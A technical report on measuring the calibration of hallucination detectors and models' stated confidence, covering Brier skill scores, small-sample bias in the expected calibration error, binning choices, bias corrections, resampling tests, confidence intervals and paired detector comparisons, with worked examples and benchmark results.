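The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions that score the same as predicting the base rate for every answer, and negative for worse ones. The detector in the example has a skill of 1 − 0.1635/0.1630, or about −0.003, so predicting the base rate of 20.5% for every answer would have scored very slightly better. The skill also equals the resolution term minus the calibration term, all divided by the base-rate variance, so a detector beats the constant prediction only if its resolution term is larger than its calibration term.

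The skill score depends on the baseline. Compared with always predicting 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25, the same detector has a skill of 0.35. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that uninformative predictions cannot all get the same score under a proper scoring rule of this kind, so there is no single standard for "no skill". They suggest requiring a detector to beat the best uninformative prediction, which on a labelled sample means always predicting the sample's base rate.

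This comparison is demanding because nobody knows the sample's hallucination rate until the answers are labeled. If a developer had expected 15% of the answers to be hallucinated and used that as the constant forecast, it would have scored 0.1660 and the detector would have beaten it. Using the sample's own rate also means that the skill score is no longer strictly proper, although the distortion disappears as the sample grows.

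*Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) tests predictions of whether a new word appears in a community in a given year. This happens 90.2% of the time, so always predicting that rate gives a Brier score of 0.088, and a low score alone does not show skill. When the statistical model behind the predictions no longer fitted the data, the skill fell from 0.24 to 0.13. The calibration term stayed below 0.001, so a calibration test alone would have missed nearly all of the loss.

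Base rates differ between multimodal models even on the same questions, because some models make more mistakes than others. For this reason, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing raw Brier scores across language models and uses a rescaled score that is 0 for always predicting the model's average success rate.

Comparing two detectors on the same answers is simpler, because the base-rate variance is the same for both. One can subtract one detector's squared error from the other's for each answer and average the differences. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this for models that forecast the same events. It includes only the questions that both models answered, because unreadable responses are not a random sample. The method doesn't directly apply to the confidence that two models state in their own answers, because the outcomes then differ as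 well as the predictions.

### Common misreadings

A low Brier score is often mistaken for evidence of good calibration. On the four answers in this report's first table, the sorting predictor is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.35 if each value has its own bin, yet its Brier score is 0.185. The perfectly calibrated constant predictor has a worse Brier score of 0.25.

Hoessly demonstrates the same problem with simulated medical data. Predictions of osteoporosis, which 7% of people in the data had, scored about 0.064 even after he added 0.1 to the true probabilities. Predictions of smoking, with a base rate of 26%, scored about 0.168 even though they were the true probabilities. The predictions with the added error look far better when judged by the Brier score alone.

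Matching the base rates does not fully solve this. In two other simulations, half of the cases were positive. Predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 when the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Predictions that exactly matched the true probabilities scored worse, at 0.200, when those probabilities clustered around one half, because the outcomes were harder to predict. The same can happen with two sets of images that produce equally many hallucinations, if the hallucinations in one are much easier to spot.

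The misreading also appears in work on language models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from prediction markets, describes a Brier score of 0.20 as "good calibration". At a base rate of 50%, that score could come from a perfectly calibrated model with a resolution of 0.05, or from a model with a resolution of 0.10 and a calibration term of 0.05, whose predicted probabilities typically differ from the observed frequencies by 22 percentage points.

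It is also wrong to dismiss a detector because its score is close to the constant's. In Hoessly's osteoporosis simulation, even the true probabilities beat the base rate by only about 0.01, because most people's risk was close to the average. The detector in the example has no skill now, but its AUROC is 0.63, so it ranks hallucinated answers somewhat above sound ones. Recalibration on the same 200 answers would raise its skill to 0.05, though this is optimistic because the same answers would be used to fit and test the corrections. With only 200 answers, a difference of 0.0005 from the constant's score is too small to distinguish from chance.

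### ConfidenceBench: accurate models with poor scores

The choice of baseline makes a large difference in *Confidence Bench*, a test of 15 text models by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026). They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, mathematics, the exact words of well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated the probability that its answer was correct. A refusal counted as a random answer with 25% confidence. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

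The baseline is a model that guesses among the four options and always states 25% confidence, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than this, although they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. The table shows these five, four other models and the volunteer. The constant and the skill are calculated here from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

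| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant at own accuracy | Skill | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 | 0.110 |
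| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 | 0.344 |

The baseline of 0.1875 is an odd standard for judging confidence because it favours a model that guesses at random. A success rate of 25% is easier to predict than one near 50%. A model that was right 69% of the time and stated 69% for every answer would score about 0.21, which is worse than the baseline. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored clearly worse than they would have by always stating their own accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same. Flash-Lite would have done much better by stating 50% every time, but nearly all of its stated probabilities were either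 close to 25% or at least 80%.

A lower Brier score does not always indicate better calibration, although Ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that it does. In their own results, Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a higher ECE. About half of Opus's lead in the Brier score comes from its higher accuracy, which lowers the base-rate variance from 0.207 to 0.190. Most of the rest probably comes from better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

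The paper also concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, because Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest Brier score. But both scores round to 0.103, and each varied between runs by more than the difference between them. The skill scores are better evidence for Opus 4.6. Gemini was right more often, so a constant confidence equal to its accuracy would already have scored 0.143. Its stated confidence improved on that baseline by 28%, while Opus 4.6's improved on its own baseline by 44%.

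## How do the two scores behave on a few hundred items?

On a finite sample, even a perfectly calibrated detector gets an ECE above zero, because the hallucination rate in a bin rarely matches the prediction exactly. The Brier score does not have this bias, but its calibration and resolution terms do.

### The ECE expected by chance

Suppose a bin holds n answers, each with a correctly predicted probability p of being hallucinated. The number of hallucinations then varies like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, so the observed rate has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, 20 answers with a 0.2 chance of being hallucinated contain 4 hallucinations on average, but 3 or 5 are nearly as likely as 4, and either puts the observed rate 0.05 away from the prediction.

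The gaps average out to zero if they keep their signs, but the ECE drops the signs before averaging. For a roughly normal distribution, the mean absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

expected absolute gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The weighted average of these gaps is the ECE expected by chance. If N answers fill B bins equally and p(1 − p) is the same in each, it is about

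0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × B/N).

The table uses a variance p(1 − p) of 0.16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2 or 0.8.

| Answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.011 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

With ten bins and 200 answers, a perfectly calibrated detector would still appear to have an expected calibration error of 0.07. The error is much larger for smaller groups. HallusionBench has only 32 map questions in each condition, and the same formula with ten bins gives about 0.18.

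The last column shows how much the ECE varies from sample to sample. For a calibrated detector, this variation is about 0.6 × √(p(1 − p)/N) regardless of the number of bins, because narrower bins have noisier gaps but the ECE averages more of them. Roelofs and colleagues also found no clear link between the variance and the number of bins in their simulations. Using more bins therefore raises the ECE without making it much less stable.

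In the 200-answer example, the bins differ in size and variance, so each needs its own calculation. The average miscount expected by chance in a bin is 0.8 × √(n_b p_b(1 − p_b)), which gives 1.6, 1.9, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.2 hallucinations for the five bins. These add up to about 8, so the ECE expected by chance is 8/200 = 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The actual miscounts add up to 18, so the observed ECE is 18/200 = 0.09. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the observed ECE, though a formal test would have to confirm this.

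An ECE that looks poor can be entirely due to chance. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) examined 868 FiveThirtyEight forecasts of ice hockey results. A Bayesian comparison gave a 99% probability that the forecasts were calibrated, yet their ECE was 0.052. Most of the forecasts were close to one half, where the variance is about 0.25, so the formula gives an expected ECE from chance alone of 0.043 with ten equally filled bins and 0.061 with twenty.

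### Why the chance value cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting 0.04 from 0.09 would overcorrect, because chance adds a lot to small gaps and very little to large ones. If the true gap in a bin is large, random variation raises the observed gap about as much as it lowers it, so the effects average out. The upward bias appears only when the variation is large enough to reverse the sign of the gap. The next table assumes ten bins of 20 answers, the same true gap in each, and a variance of 0.16.

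| True gap | Expected ECE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | +0.071 |
| 0.05 | 0.082 | +0.032 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | +0.012 |
| 0.20 | 0.201 | +0.001 |

This makes recalibration look less effective than it is. If recalibration removed all of a true gap of 0.10, the expected ECE would fall only from 0.112 to 0.071. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) also reports, using simulated models, that the bias is worse for better-calibrated models, so differences in ECE are an unreliable measure of improvement.

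The other end of the table covers badly calibrated models. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports the ECE of one, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek text model, on random subsets of WinoBias, a 771-item test of gender bias. Over 100 subsets of each size, the mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. Because the model's calibration error was so large, the small-sample bias in ECE was only about 0.02 even with 50 items.

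The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure understates the variation to expect in new data. A subset of 500 contains about two thirds of all the items, so any two such subsets overlap heavily. Corrected for this overlap, the standard deviation for 500 new items would be about 0.013.

### Simulations with a known calibration error

Nobody knows the true calibration error with real data, so Roelofs and colleagues used simulated data for which they could calculate it. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence scores and accuracies of ten image classifiers, calculated the true error from the curves, and then drew artificial samples of different sizes. They measured error as the root of the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so their figures are not directly comparable with an ECE based on absolute gaps.

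One simulation drew a million samples from a perfectly calibrated classifier, each with 200 items in 15 equal-width bins. The measured calibration error was systematically large. Even with 5,000 items, such a classifier could appear to be off by 2 percentage points.

With 200 items, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence scores were distributed. Two models with the same measured error on samples of the same size may therefore differ in calibration. This probably affects comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence, since stated confidence tends to take a few high values.

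The researchers also asked how large an error must be to be detectable in a sample, if 5% of calibrated models may be wrongly flagged. With fewer than 500 items, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 items.

Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins throughout. Most of the classifiers' scores were close to 1, so the lower equal-width bins held few items and their observed rates were very noisy. Hallucination probabilities can have the same problem in the upper bins if most of them are close to 0.

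### Choosing the number of bins

Fewer bins reduce the bias from chance, but they also let real errors of opposite sign cancel. The 200 answers show both effects.

| Bins | Observed ECE | ECE expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One per value (5) | 0.09 | 0.040 |
| Two, split at 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.023 |
| One | 0.05 | 0.018 |

The observed ECE falls by 0.04 from the first row to the last, but the chance value falls by only 0.022, so part of the drop could be real error that the wide bin hides.

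Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits for both effects. For equal-width bins, the expected distance between the ECE and the true calibration error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / N),

where L limits how fast the true hallucination rate can change as the predicted probability changes. The first term covers cancellation within bins and shrinks as the bins get narrower. The second covers chance and has the same √(B/N) form as the formula above. With more answers, the second term gets smaller, so it becomes worthwhile to use more bins and reduce the first.

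The sum is smallest when the number of bins, B, grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of answers, N. The limit then shrinks in proportion to 1 over the cube root of N, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa set B to the cube root of N, rounded down, which would mean 5 bins for 200 answers, 7 for 500 and 17 for 5,000.

The cube root is a rough guide, because the best number of bins also depends on L, which is unknown. If L is 1, minimizing the formula gives 13 bins for 200 answers. The limit is then 0.45, which is too loose to tell us almost anything about the actual size of the bias. For ten bins and 200 answers, the chance term alone is 0.26, nearly four times the 0.07 in the first table. The result is useful for showing how the bias changes with N and B.

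The best number of bins also depends on how well calibrated the detector is. A perfectly calibrated detector has no calibration error for wide bins to average out, so extra bins only add bias. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number for perfectly calibrated models was four or fewer, whatever the sample size.

They proposed a method that doesn't require choosing the number of bins in advance. It starts with two bins containing equal numbers of items and keeps adding more until the observed rates no longer rise steadily from bin to bin. On data modelled on the ten classifiers, using this method to choose among three recalibration methods led to the best one in seven cases, compared with three for the usual ECE. For perfectly calibrated models, though, it used too many bins.

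The method assumes that the true rate never falls as the prediction rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for classifiers trained to give the observed labels a high probability. Their argument is weaker for the confidence that a multimodal model writes out, since the model could well be right less often when it writes 95% than when it writes 90%.

For a few hundred answers, about five to eight equal-count bins seems reasonable if the predictions are continuous. If a detector gives only a few distinct values, using one bin per value leaves chance as the only source of bias. This works for the 200 answers because even the smallest group has 10.

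### V-ECE, an estimator that tends to be too low

The ECE is too high by chance because the same answers determine both the direction and the size of each gap. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use different answers for each. They divide the answers into five parts and use four to fit a recalibration function, which estimates the true rate at each predicted probability. For each answer in the fifth part, they use only the direction of the function's correction. If the function gives a higher rate than the detector's prediction p, the answer contributes y − p, where y is the outcome; if it gives a lower rate, the answer contributes p − y. They repeat this for each part and average the contributions.

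The expected contribution is the true absolute gap if the direction is right and minus that gap if it is wrong, so mistakes can only lower the expected result. For a calibrated detector, the expected result is zero. In the 200 answers, suppose every fit corrected 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 upward and 0.40 and 0.70 downward. The result would then be 0.09, the same as the ECE. Any fit that reversed one of these directions would change it.

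Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 yes/no classifiers for tabular data. They created artificial labels from known probabilities so they could calculate the true calibration error, which had a median of 0.012. Most estimators that used the same items for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials, while the versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. The recommended version, which fits the recalibration function with decision trees, typically gave an estimate equal to 84% of the true error.

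The ordinary ECE did better in this test than its bias might suggest. With 15 equal-count bins, it was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the recommended V-ECE, and a simpler version of V-ECE with a three-parameter recalibration curve was slightly more accurate than both. The test sets had between 947 and 9,632 items, so the results do not show how the method performs on a few hundred. With the 200 answers, each recalibration function would be fitted to about 160, of which about 33 would be hallucinated. A simple curve is probably safer than decision trees on so little data.

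No correction can completely remove the bias in estimates of expected calibration error. Consider a detector that always predicts 0.5 when the true hallucination rate is θ, so that its calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The probability of any set of n labels is a polynomial in θ, so the expected value of any estimator is also a polynomial in θ. But |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5, which no polynomial has, so no estimator is unbiased for every θ. The squared calibration error, (θ − 0.5)², is a polynomial and can be estimated without bias, which helps when estimating the Brier score's calibration term.

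### The standard error of the Brier score

The Brier score is an average over the answers, so its expected value on a random sample equals the detector's score on all the answers the sample came from. If the answers are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of the squared differences divided by √N.

For the 200 answers, the standard deviation is 0.287, so the standard error is 0.287/√200 = 0.020. Two standard errors around 0.1635 give a range of roughly 0.12 to 0.20. This range is consistent with the detector being either clearly better or clearly worse than always predicting the base rate.

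Comparing the detector and the constant on the same answers is more precise, because an answer that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Their scores differ by 0.0005, with a standard error of 0.011, about half that of the detector's score alone. The detector could still be better or worse than the constant by about 0.02, roughly twice the resolution term of 0.009.

The score's precision depends heavily on a few answers. If 8 rather than 12 of the answers with a prediction of 0.05 had been hallucinated, the score would have fallen from 0.1635 to 0.1455.

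### Correcting the calibration and resolution terms

Chance inflates the calibration term as it does the ECE, because squaring the gaps also removes their signs. In a bin with n_b answers and no true gap, the expected squared gap is p(1 − p)/n_b. Multiplying by the bin's weight, n_b/N, gives p(1 − p)/N, so a bin adds the same bias whether it holds 10 answers or 80. Chance also inflates the resolution term, because the bins' observed rates would differ even if their true rates were the same. The Brier score adds the calibration term and subtracts the resolution term, so the two biases almost cancel, and a small bias in the base-rate variance cancels the rest.

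The meteorologists Ferro and Fricker proposed a correction, which Siegert (2018), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out. It subtracts an estimate of the chance variation from the squared gap in each bin:

corrected calibration term = Σ (n_b/N) × [(h_b − p_b)² − h_b(1 − h_b)/(n_b − 1)].

The correction subtracts the same total from the resolution term and adds h(1 − h)/(N − 1), where h is the base rate. It also adds h(1 − h)/(N − 1) to the base-rate variance. For the 200 answers, the corrections are 0.00487 and 0.00082.

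| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0.00925 | 0.00438 |
| Resolution term | 0.00873 | 0.00467 |
| Base-rate variance | 0.16298 | 0.16379 |
| Brier score | 0.1635 | 0.1635 |

More than half of the calibration term was due to chance. Correcting for this lowers its square root, the typical gap, from about 10 percentage points to 7. The resolution term is now slightly larger than the calibration term, so the detector scores slightly better than the base rate instead of slightly worse. The correction removes the small advantage the constant had from using the sample's own hallucination rate, but the difference is far too small to matter.

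Siegert's main contribution is a way to estimate the variance of each term. For the 200 answers, this method gives the uncorrected calibration term a standard error of about 0.006, which is larger than the correction. The estimate therefore remains very uncertain even after correcting for bias.

A simulation tested the method on 250 forecasts at a time, with six possible predictions. Five matched the true probability, but the sixth was 1 when the true probability was 0.55. The true calibration term was 0.034. Over 100 simulations, the uncorrected term was too high by 0.0032 on average, while the corrected one was too low by 0.0012. The remaining bias is about what chance would produce in 100 simulations.

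Correcting a bias often makes an estimate more variable, but here the increase was small. The variance of the calibration term rose by about 0.5% and that of the resolution term by about 2%, and the average squared error of both terms fell. Siegert cautions that the increase in variance is not a general result and should not count against correcting the terms. For the base-rate variance, the correction slightly raised the average squared error.

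A corrected calibration term can be negative, and for a well-calibrated detector it often will be. Replacing negative values with zero makes a single result easier to interpret, but it brings back some upward bias when results from many small samples are averaged. The formula also cannot correct a bin that holds only one answer.

### When hallucinations are rare

Precision depends on both the number of answers and the number of hallucinations among them. If a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers, a sample of 300 contains about 15 hallucinations, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. The observed rate then has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, a quarter of the rate. At a rate of 50%, the standard error would be 2.9 points, but only about 6% of the rate.

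In such a sample, the ECE barely separates a perfectly calibrated detector from one that predicts 0 for every answer. With ten equally filled bins and predictions close to 0.05, the perfectly calibrated detector has an expected ECE of about 0.03 by chance, less than half the value for 200 answers at a variance of 0.16. The detector that always predicts 0 has an expected ECE of only 0.05.

Splitting the sample into bins makes the shortage of hallucinations worse. Each of ten equal bins would contain 1.5 hallucinations on average, and relabelling one answer would move its bin's observed rate by 3.3 percentage points. Most of the 285 sound answers add little information about the high predictions, because a detector that works at all gives these answers low predictions.

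The Brier score is also less precise than it seems. Always predicting 0.05 would give an expected score of 0.0475 with a standard error of 0.011, nearly a quarter of the score. Each additional hallucination in the sample would raise the score by 0.003, so four extra by chance would raise it by 0.012 with no change in the predictions.

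## How can a calibration result from a small sample be tested and reported?

The example detector has an ECE of 0.09 on its 200 answers, while a perfectly calibrated detector would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. A resampling test can show how often a perfectly calibrated detector would have an ECE of 0.09 or higher, and confidence intervals can show how large the calibration error might be and which predictions it affects.

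### Consistency resampling

Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, introduced consistency resampling to show how far the points on a reliability curve can stray from the diagonal by chance. The method assumes that the predictions are right and generates the labels they imply:

1. Keep the 200 predictions and set the real labels aside.
2. Give each answer a random new label, "hallucinated" with a probability equal to its prediction and "sound" otherwise.
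3. Compute the ECE from the new labels, using the same bins as before.
4. Repeat this at least a thousand times.
5. Find the share of the simulated ECEs that are at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

With only five distinct predictions, the p-value can be calculated exactly rather than simulated. A calibrated detector's ECE would exceed 0.065 in about 3% of samples and reach 0.09 in about 0.2%. The observed ECE of 0.09 therefore has a p-value of about 0.002, which is strong evidence that the detector is miscalibrated.

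When there are few distinct predictions, the p-value can depend on whether ties, simulated values equal to the observed one, are counted. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) counts only simulated values above the observed one, while *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) also counts ties. For the 200 answers, the p-value is 0.0018 with ties and 0.0008 without them. Counting ties is safer because leaving them out can make the test reject calibrated detectors too often.

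The p-value also depends on the score. Resampling the Brier score's calibration term instead of the ECE gives a p-value of about 0.04. The squared gaps at 0.40 and 0.70 vary a lot by chance, which makes the excess of hallucinations at 0.05 stand out less. Researchers should therefore choose the score and the bins before seeing the results.

A higher ECE is not always stronger evidence of miscalibration. In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a calibration test rejects calibration for one model but not for another with a higher estimated error. A high p-value doesn't show that a detector is calibrated, since tests on a few hundred examples often miss calibration errors of several percentage points.

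### Intervals for single bins

The test gives one verdict on all the predictions together. To find out which ones are wrong, one can calculate a confidence interval for the hallucination rate in each bin. The Wilson interval works reasonably well in small bins. It contains every rate r that satisfies

|h_b − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n_b),

where h_b is the observed rate and n_b is the number of answers in the bin. In other words, it contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within about two standard errors.

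| Predicted probability | Hallucinations found | Observed rate | 95% interval | Contains the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 of 80 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.24 | no |
| 0.10 | 9 of 60 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.26 | yes |
| 0.20 | 9 of 30 | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.48 | yes |
| 0.40 | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.52 | yes |
| 0.70 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.76 | yes |

Only the lowest prediction is clearly wrong. The gap at 0.70 is twice as large, but with only 10 answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75, a range that includes the prediction.

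Even if a detector is calibrated, there is a roughly 23% chance that at least one of five intervals will exclude the predicted rate. Testing five intervals is very unlikely to explain the result at 0.05, because if the true rate were 0.05, 80 answers would contain 12 or more hallucinations only about 6 times in 10,000.

The more familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are fine for benchmarks with thousands of items but usually much too narrow for small ones. In the extreme case of a bin with no hallucinations, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian and other alternatives, and provide a Python library for the Bayesian ones.

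### Intervals for the calibration error

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval for any score. One draws 200 answers at random from the 200, putting each back before drawing the next, and computes the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

For the ECE, this interval is usually too high. The observed gaps already include chance variation, and resampling adds more. If a detector is perfectly calibrated, the variance of the gaps doubles in the bootstrap samples, so their average size grows by a factor of √2. An ECE that averages 0.04 by chance would then average about 0.056 in the bootstrap samples. For the 200 answers, the bootstrap average is about 0.097, and the observed ECE is 0.09.

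*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) gives an interval for the squared calibration error that avoids the upward bias. The method computes each answer's error, y − p, where y is the outcome and p is the prediction. In each bin, it multiplies the errors of every pair of different answers and averages the products. If the predictions are right, the products average zero. Squaring the bin's mean error would also multiply each answer's error by itself, and these squares cause the upward bias because they are never negative.

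If all the answers in a bin have the same prediction, this estimate equals the corrected calibration term from the previous section, which is 0.0044 for the 200 answers.

The standard error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a miscalibrated detector and faster for a calibrated one, and no single normal approximation covers both cases. Sun and colleagues therefore use the formula for miscalibrated detectors to set the width of the interval, keep the interval from going below zero, and include zero only if the estimate is below a threshold calculated for a calibrated detector. Taking the square root of both ends gives an interval for the typical gap.

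Their theory assumes that predictions spread over the whole range and that the number of bins grows with the sample, so it does not strictly cover a detector with only five distinct predictions. As a rough guide, their formula gives a standard error of 0.0057 for the 200 answers and an upper limit of 0.0156, so the typical gap could be anywhere from near zero to about 12 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues tested 90% intervals on simulated samples of 100 items with a known calibration error. Their intervals contained the true error about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small. Two other resampling methods were reliable but gave wider intervals. The new method was not very sensitive to the number of bins, though its intervals contained the true error too rarely in one setting with 10 bins.

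The choice of interval changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The model's estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so it does not rule out perfect calibration.

They also tested the stated confidence of four text models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, the usual ECE was 37% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9% for Qwen-3-8B and 7% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2's miscalibration was statistically significant. The other three may still be substantially miscalibrated, because 100 questions are too few to rule that out.

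The interval is valid only if the model was not trained on the test items. When Sun and colleagues mixed training images into the test set of an overfitted image classifier, the estimated error fell, and it was almost zero when the test set contained only training images.

### Checks without bins

Medical statisticians often test risk predictions with a calibration slope and intercept instead of bins. They fit the equation

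log-odds of the true rate = a + b × log-odds of the prediction,

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Perfect calibration means that the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.

For the 200 answers, the slope is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.76, so the predictions are too spread out. Fixing the slope at 1 and fitting only the intercept tests whether the predictions are too low overall. The intercept is 0.43, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.82, so the odds of a hallucination are about 1.5 times as high as predicted.

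The slope and intercept are each estimated from all the answers, so they are easier to estimate than five separate gaps. But they can only describe a simple shift or stretch, so they could miss the errors of a detector whose predictions are too low at both ends of the scale and too high in the middle.

Isotonic regression is more flexible, because it assumes only that the true rate never falls as the prediction rises. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) uses it to choose the bins automatically. The paper's motivating example is 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, for which 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins give drastically different reliability curves.

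The algorithm begins with one group for each distinct prediction. Whenever a group has a lower observed rate than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two, continuing until the rates no longer fall from one group to the next. In the 200 answers the rates never fall, so the curve has three levels: 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. If only 3 of the 60 answers predicted at 0.10 had been hallucinated, their rate of 0.05 would have been lower than the previous group's 0.15, and the algorithm would have merged the two groups into one with a rate of 15/140, or about 0.11.

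Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration by how much the Brier score improves when the curve's rates replace the predictions. For the 200 answers this is 0.00925, the same as the uncorrected calibration term, so choosing the bins automatically does not remove the bias from chance. The algorithm also assumes that the rate rises with the prediction and merges groups wherever it falls, which can hide a real problem.

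A reliability diagram can show uncertainty in two ways. Consistency bands lie around the diagonal and show where the curve of a calibrated detector could fall. Confidence bands lie around the observed curve and show where the true rates could be. In simulations, 90% bands of both kinds were generally accurate or slightly too wide. R-universe's *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression* documents an R package that draws both.

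*Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) bases calibration tests on cumulative sums, which don't require grouping the answers. One sorts the answers by prediction and keeps a running total of hallucinations found minus hallucinations predicted. For a calibrated detector, the total fluctuates around zero. A steady rise indicates that predictions are too low, and a steady fall indicates that they are too high. For the 200 answers, the total rises to +14 after the answers at 0.20 and then falls to +10. A calibrated detector's total would get that far from zero less than 1% of the time.

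### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

The best way to compare two detectors' Brier scores is with the paired differences in squared error described earlier. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N.

Suppose a second detector gives the same predictions as the first, except that it predicts 0.10 for the 80 answers that the first put at 0.05. For each of the 12 hallucinated answers among them, its squared error is lower by 0.9025 − 0.81 = 0.0925. For each of the 68 sound ones, it is higher by 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. The other 120 answers make no difference. The second detector's Brier score is therefore better by

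(12 × 0.0925 − 68 × 0.0075)/200 = 0.003,

with a standard error of 0.0016. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.006, so the second detector is probably better, but the evidence is not conclusive. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of about 0.028, which would make the comparison useless.

The same subtraction does not work for the ECE, because a single answer has no calibration gap. One can bootstrap the difference between two ECEs by using the same resampled answers for both detectors, but the upward biases of the two ECEs may differ and so may not cancel.

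### Several questions about one image

All of these methods assume that answers are independent, which is doubtful when a test includes several questions about each image, as HallusionBench does. A dark or cluttered photograph, for example, may lead a model to hallucinate in several of its answers.

Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, found a similar problem in wind power forecasts, where errors at neighbouring times are related. Even perfectly reliable forecasts strayed further from the diagonal than allowed by consistency bars that assume independent cases. They thought independence might be acceptable for yes/no events, because forecasts with similar probabilities may be scattered over time, but questions about the same image are not scattered in this way.

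A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If there are m questions per image and the errors on the same image have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With four questions per image and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so 200 answers provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. If questions about the same image also tended to get the same prediction, the ECE expected by chance would rise from 0.04 to about 0.055. The observed ECE of 0.09 would then be less than two standard deviations above the value expected by chance, and the evidence of miscalibration would be much weaker.

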